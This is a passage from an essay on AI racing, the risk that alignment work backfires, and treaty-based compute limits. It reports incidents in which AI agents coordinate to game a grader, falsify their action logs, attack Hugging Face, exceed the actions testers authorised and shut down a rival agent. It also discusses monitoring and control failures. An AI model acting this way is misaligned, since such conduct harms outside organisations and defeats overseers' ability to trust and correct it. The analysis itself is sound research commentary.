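Amadori also thinks that safety research directly speeds up the race, because "all alignment work is capabilities work". His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. He argues that it improved models' capabilities much more than their behaviour, so models built with it were more likely to do dangerous things than their predecessors.

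He expects the same from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Even if a breakthrough let researchers read a model's internal algorithms, people with good judgement would still have to decide which of thousands of mechanisms were harmful, and that would be slow. Engineers who wanted a more capable model could measure capability with a test score and let a computer search for changes that raise it, so capabilities would improve faster than safety.

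One reader answered that human feedback is a poor example, since it is more or less a capabilities technique that researchers applied to alignment. Constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback from another AI that follows written principles, doesn't clearly make models more capable. The reader also pointed out that safety researchers often want to suppress abilities a model already has, whereas capabilities researchers want to add new ones. If researchers used interpretability to find the part of a model that stores knowledge of bomb-making, they could remove it. If they found that a model had no part for calculus, they still wouldn't know how to build one. Researchers can make a model nicer by subtracting an internal pattern associated with unkindness, but they have no pattern for "smart" to add.

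Another reader usefully distinguished the size of an AI's effects from whether its owner wants them. But customers pay for both, so a method that makes an AI's effects closer to what its owner wants can still help fund the next, larger model.

Amadori's "all" is too strong, since research into whether a model deceives its testers, for example, doesn't obviously make the model better at anything. But he is right about the methods companies adopt most eagerly, because they have the strongest reason to adopt whatever makes a product work better. When developers are racing, rivals will probably copy the commercially useful part of a safety discovery first.

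### Obedience for the wrong people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment can make misuse easier, but they don't claim that it has to. If an AI were aligned with the interests of everyone it could affect, nobody could use it against the rest. But alignment techniques work for any goal. After a company trains a model to be harmless, someone with access to its parameters can use much the same techniques to train it to be harmful. The inventors of constitutional AI, one such technique, acknowledged that it makes harmful systems easier to train.

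How much a technique helps a malicious person depends on who can use it. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it. Retraining it takes more access, and editing its internal activity takes access to the model itself. Anyone can get that access to an open-weight model, but usually only the developer or a thief has it for a closed one.

The kind of alignment researchers achieve also matters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish an AI whose goals match its owner's today from one whose goals change as its owner's do. The second kind is much less likely to turn against its owner, but it is also more useful to a would-be dictator, who needs it to follow a long plan as circumstances change. Safety researchers often want AI that people can correct from outside, which has the same drawback, because whoever gains control of the system can correct it too.

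Some governments already use these methods for political control. In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) describe how China's internet regulator reportedly has AI companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The companies train their models to refuse these prompts the same way other developers train theirs to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Censorship is much less severe than the catastrophic misuse that worries Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, but it shows that whoever chooses a model's values can use these techniques for their own ends. Ball and Hackemann still want alignment research to continue because they consider it necessary to prevent serious harm.

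Neither paper shows that alignment raises the total risk. Someone who thinks a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone can accept a considerable increase in misuse to avoid that. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also expect measures that weaken the race to reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse, which makes such measures more attractive than any technique that reduces one risk but increases the other.

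### Fixing only the faults that people can see

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* makes a subtler version of the backfire claim. Company leaders and policymakers can understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to allow an AI's release until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure or hard to explain, so they may allow the release without a solution. Dai argues that solving legible problems can do harm by bringing forward the release of a system whose illegible problems remain unsolved.

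Suppose an AI has one obvious fault that will take two years to fix and one hidden fault that will take five. If leaders wait only for the obvious one, researchers have two years to work on the hidden one. If extra funding fixes the obvious fault in one year, researchers have only that year to work on the hidden one. This resembles the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe, except that here people misjudge the danger instead of ignoring the cost to society.

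Training can also turn a visible fault into a hidden one. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) is a set of lectures by Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, with an introduction by Rob Wiblin. Christiano argues that today's training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano says nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

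Dai's argument is weak where it assumes that leaders wait for obvious problems to go away. OpenAI released Astra even though its testers said they couldn't determine whether it was safe. David Robinson, who led the writing of Astra's safety report, later resigned. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. If developers release systems with obvious faults anyway, fixing those faults makes the world safer without bringing the release forward. Dai's argument therefore applies best to cautious developers, or to places where a regulator can refuse a release but doesn't understand the hidden problems.

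### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented case of misaligned AI during this race. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test its models' hacking ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and it gave some of them tasks that turned out to be impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

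The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, so they could get it to pass them on impossible tasks. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that METR thinks would have worked. They didn't use it, because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days looking for a way to make the cheating look legitimate, which led to the attack on another company. The episode closely fits Christiano's warning, because the prospect of a penalty didn't make these agents stop cheating, and they put much more effort into hiding it.

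OpenAI did not notice the agents' attack on Hugging Face until nearly a week after it ended. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

METR's account has some limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact information that wasn't public. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The headline of Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports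 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, promised a list of what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

Impossible tasks, weak isolation and late detection look like the results of haste, but METR didn't investigate how OpenAI made its decisions, so none of this proves that competition caused the incident. The incident does show that a leading developer's alignment training, containment and monitoring could all fail in the same week. Christiano and Wiblin say the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. But the agents weren't trying to take over completely, and they didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome.

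### What a careful developer does under pressure

Anthropic is a better test of whether good intentions survive a race, because it says more about safety than most of its rivals and has made real sacrifices for it. Amodei says that Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, after it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, a limited group of partners used them for defence. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei estimates that the delay probably sacrificed much of a several-month lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team facing a bitter rival would have had little reason to wait so long.

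Anthropic has also dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. The commitment was missing from the third version of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from a longer list of what it thinks every company should have to do. If safety requires everything on that list, then by its own account Anthropic may fall short while others race. A sincere developer would behave this way if it believed that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

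Anthropic's own tests have gone wrong too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but had connected them by mistake. A July search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the cases, which dated from January. Anthropic found it in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

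Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's separate tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had turned off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in models for general release, so the result shows the model's own inclinations fairly directly but is a poor measure of the danger to ordinary users.

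In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. In one experiment, Mythos 5 had shut down another agent that was competing with it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in the remaining cases.

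METR checked this reasoning in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

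Limited capability is a poor safeguard in a race, because every developer is trying to make its models more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But if limited capability is what keeps the risk low, and capability is growing twice as fast as before, researchers have much less time to develop alignment methods that can keep it low instead.

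Careful developers in 2026 did more for safety than the simplest racing model predicts, but less than they themselves thought was needed. Their research found real problems, though often after those problems had caused damage. It hadn't yet produced a method that outsiders trusted to keep a much more capable model safe.

### Research that keeps its value in a race

Some kinds of alignment research keep much more of their value than others when developers respond by going faster, so the claim that alignment work is worth little without enforceable limits is too broad.

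In the racing model, research is most likely to lower risk when it reduces the time and money that precautions take, because developers then gain less by skipping them. One example is monitoring that runs automatically and barely slows a model down. Its value still depends on what it catches, and a fast, cheap monitor that misses hidden misbehaviour could be worse than a slow, expensive one that people know they need.

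Safety methods that work on far more capable systems are also valuable, because a large enough reduction in danger outweighs any speedup in AI development, but they are hard to find. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. This work may well produce nothing in time, but if it succeeds, the gain in safety would be hard for competition to cancel out.

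Research that exposes hidden problems can help even if nobody knows how to fix them, and Dai recommends making illegible problems legible. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. Investigators could also remove parts of the training data to find out which parts caused the behaviour. The results would help rival companies and regulators, and would give a malicious owner little help. A developer could still misuse them by training away the symptom and leaving the cause in place.

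Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on AI control and on robustness, which keeps an AI's behaviour stable despite unusual inputs or attempts to trick it. Neither makes an AI much more obedient to a malicious owner. However, a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. Control could have prevented the Hugging Face attack if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but it also lets a company keep using models it has good reason not to trust.

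Research is most likely to lose its value when it makes an already useful model a little more obedient or removes the last obvious fault before a release. Companies will pay for this work anyway because it helps them sell their products. A charity or government with a limited safety budget should usually spend it on something else.

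## Whether forbidden AI development can be detected and stopped

In the racing model, the regulator who kept both teams careful always knew what they were doing. A real regulator would have to find developers who may be hiding. A trained model is a computer file that fits on a few hard drives, and the methods behind it are in published papers or known to people who change jobs. Many people who would like to stop reckless developers therefore doubt that it can be done.

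Most proposals get round this by monitoring the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and a great deal of electricity. The chips are expensive, and very few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine those factories need, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory the chips use. Inspectors could monitor this supply chain fairly easily, and a rival would find it very hard to copy in secret. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so whoever controls new production gradually gains control of most of the world's stock.

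### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed design is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* explains the treaty's fifteen articles more briefly. The numbers in the draft are best guesses that negotiators could change.

The United States and China would join first. They would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree, and a technical body under it would coordinate inspections. They would then press every other country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

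Either founding member could block a stricter limit, which is the veto problem that Bostrom and colleagues describe. To partly address this, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The rules for training depend on the total compute a run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
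| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling is deliberately below the amount of training compute developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. People could keep using those models. The technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

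A second limit would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility. This complements the first limit, because 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move the smaller ones into declared facilities, and submit a register of locations, types, quantities and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

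The danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and each government would assume that the other had hidden some. Registering only new chips would be simpler, but the old ones would stay unmonitored until they wore out.

Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. The draft allows for resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to check that the results match. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent a data centre from training large models while still letting it serve customers. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

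This is much better at catching the training of a new model than the misuse of an old one. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably weren't good enough at AI research for such misuse to matter much. That is now doubtful, because METR's researchers think the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Inspectors would have to check whether a permitted model was helping to design a forbidden one.

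### Restricting research, and punishing violations

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training across many small sites and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think a limit on compute would fail without a ban. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these people, track where they worked, protect whistleblowers, and put auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden work.

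There are precedents for controlling dangerous knowledge and the people who have it. Under a 1946 American law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills. But bomb designers needed uranium or plutonium to make a weapon, while an AI researcher can test many ideas on a few chips. It would also be hard to watch tens of thousands of researchers when a secret project might need only a few dozen. This seems to me the weakest part of the design.

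Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a member that suspected cheating could request an inspection at short notice, and a country that received a formal inquiry would have five days to answer. The council could respond to a confirmed violation with more monitoring, sanctions, or a demand that the country give up hardware. Countries that stayed out of the treaty couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country or group, inside or outside the treaty, tried to build superintelligence, members could use narrow cyber or military attacks as a last resort. They would have to explain their reasons in public, limit the harm to others, and end the attacks when the project stopped.

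A member could leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others would make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. This is rather optimistic, since a government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose commercial and military secrets. Technology companies and financial markets would suffer, and officials could abuse the monitoring powers. Because the chips would stay in place, a country that broke the treaty could also start training almost immediately. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but people would also lose today's AI.

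An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), set the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21. It was stricter in that it would have banned the possession and use of any system above the ceiling, which would now outlaw dozens of models that people use every day. It was much looser on verification and research. Countries would have reported their own hardware and negotiated an inspection agency later. The proposal included no general ban on research into better algorithms, which Miotti expected to continue, and it planned for yearly conferences to lower the ceiling.

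### How small a secret project could be

Whether inspectors could find a secret project depends mainly on how many chips it needs. Anthropic published evidence on this on 4 December 2026. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a statement by Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. The models below that threshold included some that had advanced the frontier.

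The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to perform that many operations if, as MIRI assumes, the chips run at half their theoretical maximum speed.

| H100s in the cluster | How hard it is to find, in MIRI's judgement | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Hard | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
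| 10,000 | Probably findable | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |

For now, inspectors have the advantage. A cluster that could repeat a 10^26 FLOP training run within a few months is large enough for intelligence agencies to find, and one small enough to hide would take years. The inspectors' advantage is probably even greater in practice, because a secret team would need extra compute for failed experiments and would lack much of Anthropic's expertise.

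The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, argues that the disclosure undermines most proposed treaties that rely on monitoring compute. One reader replied that the disclosure covered only most of the models and that Anthropic's strongest ones probably used more compute, guessing 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Claude Fable 5.

Plan A is a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a verified deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime its linchpin. Unlike MIRI's proposal, Plan A would let AI development continue for some years, with the research published, and then pause it when models matched human geniuses. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification hardware might add 0.1–1% to the cost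 of a new one. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan aims to track 98.5% of chips.

The remaining 1.5% would be 15,000 chips out of every million. If someone could gather those into one cluster, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 weeks. Plan A can tolerate this while development continues, because a secret project with so few chips would fall further behind the open ones, which could presumably defend against it. Under a halt like MIRI's, the open projects stop and a secret project can catch up, so a halt needs much better detection than Plan A does.

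### How efficiency wears away a limit

A limit on compute restrains capability only as long as capability needs compute. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10^26 FLOP today, which is 100 times MIRI's ceiling, and the compute needed for the same result falls threefold every year. After t years it needs 10^26 / 3^t, and it fits under the ceiling when 3^t reaches 100:

t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

At that point a developer could train the system legally, but only with permission from American and Chinese inspectors. After about 8.4 years, the compute needed to train it would fall to 10^22 FLOP. The developer could then train it in a week on 16 H100s without telling anyone.

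Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. The table compares it with other estimates, and the first two of those come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Years until a system 100 times over the limit fits |
|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (range 1.8–6.4×) | 4.6 (2.5–7.9) |
| Prices of open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2× (range 1.5–6.8×) | 3.9 (2.4–10.7) |
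| Range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 2.6–6.6 |
| Public contest to train a small model quickly, since May 2024 | 5–6× | 2.6–2.9 |

Threefold is a reasonable central estimate, but it is very uncertain. The second row measures the cost of running models rather than training them, so it is only indirect evidence. The contest figure comes from The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, which reports that volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes on the same hardware. Small models are easy to experiment on, so frontier developers may not improve as fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found yearly gains that differed by a factor of 16.

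Efficiency may also have improved faster in 2026 than any of these estimates suggest. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Using more compute also lowers loss, so efficiency isn't necessarily improving seven times faster. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years of accumulated research, and then scaled up. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. If that is right, the loss may not keep falling this fast, though OpenAI also thinks AI could bring an avalanche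 of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, at the scale of training common in 2023, to the switch to one design, the transformer. A comparable invention could use up years of a treaty's safety margin almost at once. The paper also reports that over about a decade, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient at large scale, by one estimate, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for very small training runs. If the best new methods show their advantages only in large runs, banning large runs would make them harder to discover, which would help enforcement.

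An inspection agency could keep lowering the limits to match. But an H100 has 3 to 10 times the computing power of most home computers, so the cluster limit of 16 H100s equals 48 to 160 home computers. If that limit fell by two-thirds each year, it would reach a single home computer in about 3.5 to 4.6 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

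This is why they restrict research. If the restrictions slowed the yearly gain from 3× to 1.2×, a system 100 times over the limit would take about 25 years to fall under it. How long the halt lasts depends far more on how well the restrictions work than on where negotiators first set the limit.

### Copies, old chips and new factories

Distillation lets a developer train an advanced model with much less compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model, and it then beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That cluster is just small enough that MIRI would leave it unmonitored, and the training used far less compute than MIRI would require developers to report.

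However, distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has. Under a worldwide halt, nobody would be training stronger models for others to copy. Distillation is a much bigger problem for a rule that lets leading companies continue and tries to hold everyone else back.

Open-weight releases also make the abilities of the best closed models public within about a year. Once a dangerous model is public, a limit on training doesn't stop people from running it, which takes far fewer chips than training it. For models that are already public, the MIRI draft would prevent only large modifications. A halt therefore has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model, or governments will have to control how people use chips as well as what they train.

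Waiting also makes existing chips harder to control. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. Most of it goes into big data centres that are easy to find, but if the hidden share stays the same, hidden computing power more than doubles every year.

China's own chip industry matters most if China stays out of a treaty. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best, but they weaken export controls because no American rule can stop Huawei from selling them in China. If China joined the treaty, inspectors would watch Huawei's suppliers just as they would watch TSMC.

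### Measuring something other than compute

Some developers would rather limit a model's abilities, or a measure that tracks them more closely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI proposes shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss curve, but noted that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in later training. His best example appears in the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on an index of capabilities (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that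 developers could game the measure. He prefers a combination of capability tests, resident auditors, and delays before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

These measures could work well for companies that let inspectors in. They are little help in finding secret projects, because nobody can measure a model's loss remotely. To find those, governments would still need to count chips.

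McCandlish says that Anthropic now recommends regulating large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold it supported in California. If progress is threefold a year, the lower threshold offsets only about two years of it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could also try to stop each other without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build an AI that could dominate it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, they all have little to gain from racing ahead.

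Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this kind of deterrence largely exists already, because big data centres are hard to protect. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what each step of escalation means and by building data centres far from cities. Deterrence has the great advantage that rivals don't need to trust each other or sign anything.

But MAIM could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack first, based on its spies' judgement of how close a rival is to a dangerous system, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack that everyone can see. OpenAI writes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss, so a foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to know. If the chance of a false alarm leading to a serious attack were 2% each year, the chance of at least one such attack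 in 30 years would be about 45%. A state that expected an attack would also have good reason to hide its data centres, bury them, or strike first.

The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme are a partial precedent for stopping AI development by force. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war, but it only delayed the programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could if their AI projects were attacked. Sabotaging an AI project might delay it even less, because its owner could keep copies of the model elsewhere.

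Some plans try to make the threat less dangerous by having both sides agree on it beforehand. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, which would give each side a way to disable the other's new chips if the deal collapsed. They might use remote kill switches, or build the data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. This is much safer than bombing Virginia or Shanghai, but it can't replace an agreement because both sides would have to accept the arrangement first.

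Threats work best against governments with large, visible projects and a lot to lose. They would do little to deter a small group that nobody can find, and more efficient training would make such groups more dangerous.

### Enforcement for a few years and enforcement for good

If the United States and China both wanted a halt, they could probably enforce one for several years. A project at the level of 2026's frontier still needs thousands of chips. The data centre housing them would be hard to hide, and a factory for making advanced chips would be even harder to hide. A law that closed the big laboratories and ended publication would also slow progress considerably, even if some people broke it, because most researchers want a legal job and a public career.

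It is much harder to see how they could do this for several decades, which is how long Amadori expects it to take before secret projects become difficult to rule out. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, it falls about 59,000-fold in ten years. Plan A assumes it would take about ten years before someone could build a dangerous system on compute that nobody can track, and one reader of *backslashN's Shortform* thought Anthropic's disclosure meant that a pause couldn't last as long as the plan supposed. A longer halt requires a research ban that works in every country, including against people who make discoveries by accident.

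Control over the most advanced chip factories could last longest, because better algorithms don't make a factory smaller or cheaper. But if ordinary computers became powerful enough to train a dangerous system, governments would have to stop those factories from making ordinary computers too, and collect the ones people already owned. Scher and colleagues don't propose anything like this. They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of successes and broad agreement that their methods worked on superintelligence, and they accept that the treaty might fail before then.

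## Whether governments can act in time

The United States and China could probably enforce a halt for several years, but only if they agreed to one before somebody built a dangerous system. Many people who accept the rest of the argument for prevention doubt that the two countries will do so, because they think governments are too slow, too divided or too short-sighted to make binding rules in time.

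### The speed objection

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and politics to Treebeard, a talking tree. Treebeard takes a full day to say hello, so the hobbits can hardly get him to defend his forest in time. In four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Amodei thought another year or two of similar progress would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Congress can take longer than that to pass one law.

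Legislators also have good reasons to wait. The Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei cites, is that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A detailed AI law from 2023 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. But if a government waits until the danger is obvious, it still has to start a process that takes years.

The European Union's AI Act shows how slowly governments can act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Negotiators had to add them, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

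A law can also be out of date before it passes. In July 2026 two members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By December, Anthropic had disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that. As training gets more efficient, companies could build increasingly capable models without coming under the law.

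Political opposition can stop a rule altogether. In Utah, a Republican's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, a far milder rule than a licence. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then told the state senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to give notice. A worldwide agreement would have to overcome this kind of resistance in dozens of countries, several of whose governments hope to win the AI race.

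Together, these points make a strong case that governments will adopt binding rules only after the systems those rules are meant to stop already exist. If the first serious failure is irreversible, governments won't be able to learn from it.

Amodei uses the argument to urge governments to act faster. In June he already wanted government to have the testing and blocking powers in his November principles, modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, his proposals went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

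### Four earlier attempts to restrain a technology

Governments have restrained dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. The table gives the time from an early warning or proposal to a binding rule. Choosing the starting date takes some judgement, because people had often worried for years before anyone proposed a rule.

| Technology | Time to a binding rule | How anyone checks | Who broke it |
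|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years (1945–1970) | International inspectors account for declared nuclear material | Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
| Biological weapons | 7 years (1968–1975) | No inspections | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale |
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | 15 years (1974–1989) | Countries report production, and scientists sample the air | Russia in the 1990s, and illegal producers in China in the 2010s |
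| Editing genes that children inherit | 6 years in China (2015–2021), with no worldwide treaty | Almost no inspection | The scientist He Jiankui |

In June 1945, before the bombing of Hiroshima, scientists on the Manhattan Project warned the American government that using the bomb would start an arms race. A plan for international control of atomic energy failed the next year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and it let those five keep them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and they built nuclear weapons too. Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

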